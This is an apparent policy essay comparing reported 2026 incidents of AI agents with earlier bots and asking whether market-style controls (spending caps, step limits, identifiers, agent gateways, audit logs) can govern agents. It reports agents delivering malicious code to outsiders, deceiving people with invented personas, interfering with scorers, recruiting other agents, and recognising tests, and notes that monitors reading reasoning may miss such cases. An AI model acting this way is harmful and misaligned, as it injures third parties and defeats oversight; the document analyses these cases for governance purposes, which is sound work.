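AISI then tried eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models may have improved, or they may only be better at recognising a test, since they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour. Astra may have attacked more freely than it would in the real world, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

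### Did any earlier bot do this unprompted?

Both incidents combine several kinds of conduct, and some have a longer history than others.

Bots have worked around restrictions for decades. Bidder's Edge got past eBay's blocks, but its staff decided to do it. Programs that learned such tricks by themselves mostly stayed in laboratories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, describes a program that evolved repairs for faulty software. A test compared the software's output with a file of correct answers. The program deleted the file and made the software output nothing, so the empty output matched the missing file. The OpenAI agents had a very similar aim when they tried to interfere with their scorer, but they also broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test.

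Bots have long deceived strangers, for example by posing as many different ticket buyers, but their owners write that deception. The best example of learned deception from before today's models is probably a 2017 experiment at Facebook, in which Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to negotiate over items such as books and hats. Some of the programs learned to feign interest in an item they did not want so that they could later concede it. This was a small bluff inside a game with fixed rules, whereas Mythos 5 invented people and used them to deceive a man who was not knowingly playing a game.

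Recruiting other agents is the behavior with the weakest precedents in earlier software. The Morris worm spread by copying itself, as Morris had programmed it to do, and Calvano's programs influenced one another only through prices. No crawler, trading algorithm or softbot described so far requested help from an independent program or persuaded one to give up its own task.

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test. Engineers had written that software, but Lehman and Clune's collection includes a case where similar behaviour evolved without being programmed. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each new one separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stopped reproducing while it lasted. They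 were responding to a fixed pattern in the test, so Ofria could prevent this by making the pattern random. A language model, by contrast, can use many small clues to work out what a test is for, and it can also wrongly decide that a real person is part of a test.

Laboratory programs had already learned to cheat a test, bluff and hide from an examiner. None of the deployed bots in the earlier cases did anything comparable unless a person had arranged it, with the possible exception of pricing software, where the evidence of learning is indirect.

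### Only optimisation?

A sceptic could say that all of this is one familiar mistake. People reward a system for raising a number that stands in for what they want, and the system raises it in a way they dislike. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which boats earned points for hitting targets. The program circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average.

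The July incidents fit this account quite well. The agents faced tasks where only the hidden code counted, and some were impossible. If the account is right, words like "deceive" and "recruit" may make an engineering error sound like a crime, as Shneiderman complained in 1997. It also suggests sensible repairs, such as removing impossible tasks and penalising forbidden methods.

One answer is that the boat had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the score, whereas the agents did. Their instructions named the only weakness they were allowed to use, and many of them wrote that the attack was outside the task before joining it. When asked, Mythos 5 could state that its attack would hurt somebody. The models had a usable description of the limit but did not follow it, and correcting the score would not necessarily change that.

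Some agents did not pursue their own scores, which is another difficulty for the sceptical view. They ended their runs early or risked missing their targets so that others could learn something. A defender of the view can reply that training on many tasks may have rewarded cooperation, so agents kept cooperating even when it no longer helped their scores. This is plausible, though the investigators could not check it. But it would mean that the poor objective was in months of earlier training rather than in the July test, which makes it much harder to find.

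The sceptic is probably right about where the conduct came from, but that doesn't make it easy to predict or correct. Calvano's programs could choose only from 15 prices, while an agent with a web browser can do far more than anyone could list. The agent's written reasoning helps investigators, and neither July inquiry could have got far without it. But if a model wrongly concludes that its target is fictional, a monitor that reads its reasoning may accept that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

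### How far the precedents reach

The injuries in these cases are not new. Drivers and tenants have overpaid before, and people broke into companies and tricked software maintainers long before AI agents did.

The mechanism is only partly new. Earlier programs also learned harmful shortcuts to a reward, and the experiments on pricing and evolution are good precedents for that. But the July agents also chose from an open-ended range of actions, persuaded other agents in words, and continued after writing down the reason to stop. No earlier program in these comparisons did all three, even in a laboratory.

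Pricing software may have harmed more people than AI agents have. If the German study is right, it has taken money from many drivers, while AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. The known cases of AI agents attacking outsiders come mostly from tests, many with safety filters off, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they are not isolated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported incidents, and AISI has searched about 40,000 of its older transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An attack that drew in 700 agents within days suggests that a failure outside a test could grow quickly.

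AI agents differ most from these earlier systems in how their harmful conduct can be remedied. Knight could have deleted Power Peg, and a court can order RealPage to stop using certain data. Developers can retrain a model that has learned to attack strangers, but they cannot yet be sure whether it has stopped doing so or has learned to recognise the test. Until they can, dependable protection has to come from outside the model. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

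## Whether the earlier controls can be applied to today's agents

Since 2010, financial regulators have required pre-trade controls that operate outside the trading program. So perhaps society already knows how to govern autonomous software and only has to extend the rules from trading to shopping, email and programming.

### The case for reusing old controls

Much of this case comes from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast about his Atlantic essay "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He begins with the Morris worm, the flash crash and the Amazon book about flies. He thinks people may well have learned from these episodes, but that "nobody owned putting the lesson into practice".

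One of Zittrain's remedies is to have AI agents stop after a set number of steps until a person restarts them. The idea comes from the "time to live", a number carried by every packet of data on the internet. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and when it reaches zero the router discards the packet, so a misdirected packet cannot circle forever. Telescript set a similar limit on time in the 1990s, but a limit on steps better suits software that can do a day's work in a few minutes.

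He also proposes that agents carry labels. A licence plate lets the police trace a car without telling passers-by who is driving, and a label could do the same for an agent. To encourage companies to use labels, the law could cap the damages they owe when a labelled agent does harm.

Time to live works because the routers that handle a packet do the counting. Only the software that runs an AI agent can count its steps, and whoever controls that software can set the limit at a million. Zittrain suggests showing the limit on the agent's label, so that others can be wary of an agent with a million steps, but this requires the label to be accurate. An agent that starts helpers would also have to share one allowance with them, or each helper could start with the full number of steps.

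Finance offers more direct support for reusing earlier controls. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, finds that existing controls already manage many of the risks of AI in trading. It argues that risk depends on the scope and complexity of the task, not on the technique, and that firms should monitor what a model does instead of trying to explain its decisions. But in the most common use it describes, AI is a small part of a larger system, such as a module that recommends where to trade. By the same reasoning, an agent with a broad assignment and many tools is riskier than such a module.

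US bank regulators have been more hesitant. Their revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, according to the blog post *Agent Risk Management*. Its author still thinks the guidance's principles apply to these systems.

The argument from finance also assumes that the agent belongs to a financial firm. Suppose 20,000 customers of one bank each tell an agent to keep their savings wherever the interest is highest. A rival bank raises its rate one morning, and by noon the agents have moved an average of $30,000 each, or $600 million in total. Every transfer is within its limit, and the customers' bank may know only that they connected some outside service to their accounts.

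### What made market rules enforceable

Trading rules worked as well as they did because five conditions held:

- **Licensed firms.** A broker needs permission to operate and can lose it.
- **A gateway.** An order has to pass through a broker and an exchange to have any effect, so both can check it.
- **A quantity.** Shares and money are easy to count, and software can compare them with a limit.
- **Complete records.** Investigators could reconstruct Knight's morning and see which accounts traded during the flash crash.
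- **A regulator that can fine.** The SEC could punish Knight without proving that anyone meant to cause harm.

On the early Web, anyone could run a crawler without a licence, compliance with robots.txt was voluntary, and each site kept records only of its own visitors. Sites could limit the number of requests, but Bidder's Edge hid its requests behind other addresses. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, mention a more recent case in which someone fraudulently obtained over $10 million in Spotify royalties by generating music automatically and streaming it through fake accounts.

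Whether the earlier controls can be applied to today's AI agents depends on who runs the agents. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its user may not need a provider.

| Condition | Agent run by a company | Individual's agent, hosted by a provider | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed firm | The firm is identifiable, but seldom needs a licence to run agents | The provider is identifiable; the user may be only an account name | Often nobody whom outsiders can identify |
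| Gateway | The firm can route its agents through its own checks | The provider can check actions that pass through its servers | Only the banks, websites and other services the agent uses |
| Quantity | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Complete records | Possible, if the firm keeps them | Split between the provider and the sites visited | The user can delete them or never keep any |
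| Regulator that can fine | Yes in some industries, under general law in others | Can reach the provider more easily than the user | Has to find the user first |

Agents run by companies most resemble trading algorithms. Individuals are harder to supervise, and Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) predicts that careless users will let experimental agents erase data, use up budgets and make large transactions. A provider could still act somewhat like a broker, since it stands between millions of users and the outside world, but an open-weight model running on a private computer has no such intermediary.

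Even a good gateway may be easier to avoid than an exchange, because an AI agent can sometimes get around a block by asking a stranger for help, which a trading algorithm blocked by an exchange cannot do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and Axios describes marketplaces where agents hire people for jobs in the physical world.

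Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work poorly on AI agents. Bonuses and the threat of prison do not motivate an AI agent, and designing one to seek money would create the conflict of interest that such controls are supposed to prevent. Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence, which incentives do not fix.

This is a strong argument against treating an AI agent like an employee, but market rules never tried to motivate an algorithm. In the Knight case, the SEC fined the firm. Kolt's doubts about monitoring matter more here. People are too slow to watch agents closely, and AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. A pre-trade control avoids both problems because it only compares two numbers. Whether a similar control can work for another task depends on whether that task has a suitable number to check.

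### A limit for an agent that shops

Suppose the florist uses an agent to buy ribbon and vases. She sets a limit of $80 per order and $200 in any 24 hours. Let x be the price of a new order, S what the agent has spent in the past 24 hours, and P the value of orders it has placed but not yet paid for. An order goes through only if:

x ≤ 80 and S + P + x ≤ 200

If an agent has spent $120, has $50 of orders waiting and tries to buy a $40 vase, the total would be $210, which is over the limit, so the order fails. If the check ignored the waiting orders, the vase order would pass, and an agent that placed ten orders at once could spend far more than the limit before the first payment arrived.

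The florist can also use the limit to work out how much she could lose. If she checks her statement once a week, the agent can spend at most 7 × $200 = $1,400 before she notices. A weekly limit of $600 would lower that maximum. The bank should enforce these limits on a card that only the agent uses, because then no text the agent reads can change them. She also has to keep her other card numbers where the agent can't access them.

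P should include every payment she cannot cancel, so a two-year subscription contract at $15 a month counts as $360 rather than $15. Refunds should not restore the allowance immediately, or the agent could repeatedly buy and return vases at the shops' expense.

However, a spending limit would not stop Karnow's imaginary travel agent from reserving five floors of a hotel if the hotel took no deposit. To protect itself, the hotel needs its own limit on the number of rooms a customer can book, and a way to tell when fifty bookings under different names come from one customer.

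### A limit for an agent that edits code

The florist's spending limit works because her loss on purchases has a known relationship to the quantity she caps:

loss ≤ k × quantity

For money spent on goods, k is at most 1, because at worst she pays for something worthless. The same is true of shares a firm buys.

Now suppose that a second agent maintains the florist's website. The number of lines it changes, though the obvious quantity to use, is a poor measure of the harm it could do. If the agent replaces one "greater than" sign with a "less than" sign in the code that blocks suspicious orders, the site will accept the large orders and refuse the small ones. Renaming a product category might change 5,000 lines and harm nobody. No value of k fits both cases. Counting files or commands fails for the same reason, since a single command deleted PocketOS's database.

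A workable limit for this agent has to restrict what it can reach:

1. It edits a copy of the site, with invented customer data and no passwords for live systems.
2. It may change product pages, but not the files that control payments, permissions, tests or releases.
3. It stops after 500 steps or $20 of computing, whichever comes first.
4. Separate software runs tests that the agent cannot edit, and a person decides whether to accept the changes.
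5. The new version goes to 1% of customers for an hour. If errors double, the release system restores the old version.

The $20 limit protects only the florist's computing budget. With the trial release, the florist can again limit a useful quantity, the number of people exposed. If the site has 100,000 customers, a bad change initially reaches 1,000 of them. But the trial will miss a flaw that appears a month later, and it offers little protection if the new version alters a database that all customers share.

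Partial releases carry their own risk, as Knight's eighth server showed, so the two versions of the florist's site must be able to run side by side. The person who approves the changes may also rely on an assumption that later becomes false, such as which database a settings file points to. Dykstra would require people to state such assumptions and review them as the system changes.

Setting up these five steps takes much more work than typing "$200" into a banking app, and another program would need different steps. Today's agents can still be limited from outside, as trading algorithms were, but not with a single number that is easy to set and inspect.

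### Identifiers and records

Chan and colleagues want to build the missing conditions outside the agent. They compare training a safer model to training drivers, and their own proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras. Several of these proposals could work together when the florist's agent visits a shop:

1. The florist proves who she is to a trusted intermediary.
2. The agent receives an identifier that other programs cannot easily forge. It applies to her particular agent, not to every copy of the same model.
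3. The shop checks the identifier and any certificates attached to it, such as one stating which tools the agent can use. It does not see her name.
4. If the agent starts helpers, their identifiers link back to it, so they can share one spending limit.
5. If the agent commits fraud, the shop can ask the intermediary to identify the florist, under rules about who may ask and when.

This goes further than the signatures that some agents already attach to web requests, which identify the company behind an agent but not necessarily the user. It would make limits per person possible, and a court would know whom to summon, though it would still have to decide who should pay.

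Certificates are the weakest part. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the certificate was most useful to sites that had trouble earning trust otherwise. Karnow's registry could have had the same problem. An inspector can at least test whether an agent is unable to reach a payment system, but current science cannot establish that an agent will never deceive anybody.

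The closest equivalent to an exchange's gateway is an "agent channel", a separate entrance to a website for agents. If a worm began to spread between agents, the site could close that entrance and keep serving people. Sites could attract agents to it by making it faster and simpler than the ordinary pages. Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that sites might have to do this soon, before agents became good at using websites designed for people. Comet and Muse can now use such websites, and their makers have had little reason to choose an entrance that Amazon could close.

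Records are easier to produce. Kolt notes that software can log its own actions in more detail than any employee would, and that developers can often read an agent's reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. The log should therefore record inputs, actions and permissions, whatever explanation the agent gives. JPMorgan Chase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) adds that any tampering with these records should be detectable and that controls must operate when an agent acts. A bank has the staff and the legal incentive to do this, but someone running an open-weight model at home may have neither, so Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and businesses that such agents deal with.

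### Rules proposed or adopted in 2026

Most of the recent measures concern identity. In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). A US intelligence official has called for something similar, but the government has no unified way to identify agents across its own agencies, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

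Estonia has drafted a plan to let people register a code for an agent, separate from their own code. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that authorities could look up whom an agent represents, and that each person could register only one agent at first. Experts warn that the register could create security risks and miss its goals. It would probably miss agents that use their owner's ordinary login, since they would still look like the owner.

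In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, with a duty to put the client first, like a financial adviser's (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). This would address the problem Zittrain raises of a free shopping agent that quietly favours whoever pays its maker. It would do less for the hotel with five floors of empty rooms, because an agent can put its user first and still harm others.

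Penalties have lagged behind. The safety pact that the White House announced with AI companies on 29 September has no penalties and leaves enforcement to the companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), says that reporting security incidents became compulsory on 9 October, but that the penalties are still unclear. If this is right, regulators will get better records.

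Payments are probably the most promising place for a gateway, because a shopping agent has to pay somehow. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* argues that identification systems built for payments could also help websites control agents in ways robots.txt could not. But International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that a 40-member industry body governs the standard agents use to spend money, and that the US government has issued no rules of its own.

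Cars may be a better precedent than stock markets for agents that individuals run, because millions of ordinary people register and insure their cars. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) draws on British law on self-driving vehicles. Under that law, responsibility moves from the person in the car to the maker when the car drives itself, and insurers pay victims first and recover the money afterwards. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, with developers bearing more responsibility at the higher levels.

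The comparison with cars is limited because a car does one kind of job and cannot copy itself. Tying responsibility to control could also reward people for giving up control, a danger that Kolt discusses. A user who turned off every approval might owe less than one who checked each purchase. Interface's separate standards for how users set up their agents could prevent this, but only if they treat turning off a sensible check as careless.

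### Privacy, cost and control of the gateways

Records tied to an identifier that follows an agent everywhere could reveal a lot about its owner, such as which clinic the agent contacted, which newspaper it wrote to and when the owner was away. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that weaker anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. If these records leaked, attackers could also learn which websites an agent often reads and plant instructions there.

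Having an intermediary hold the names reduces this danger, but makes the intermediary a valuable target for thieves and governments. A reasonable compromise would be to require identification only for agents that can do serious damage. For example, an agent that only reads public web pages could stay anonymous, but one that moves money or changes other people's records would have to be identified.

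A large bank can afford approvals, logs and staff to investigate them, but a florist may find that these controls cost more than the agent saves her. Shops may also resist a right to undo agents' purchases, because they could no longer predict their sales. Cheap limits that a bank or provider switches on by default would suit small businesses better than a duty to design their own.

The hardest objection is that a few companies could control the gateways. If every agent needed an identifier from one of them, they could shut out competitors or refuse to recognise identifiers their competitors issue. Amazon has already blocked other companies' shopping agents while testing its own. Zittrain takes this objection seriously. He once wrote a book celebrating an internet on which people could launch something new without permission, and he still thinks much of the internet's benefit came from this.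 Open-weight models preserve some of that freedom, so a rule strict enough to stop every anonymous agent would also stop many harmless experiments.

Public standards that any provider can meet would help, along with a right to appeal when a site rejects an agent. But a bad standard can be difficult to replace. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another where to send traffic, and it accepts their claims without checking them. In 2008 a provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that can verify the claims exists, but providers have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little from switching until many others have.
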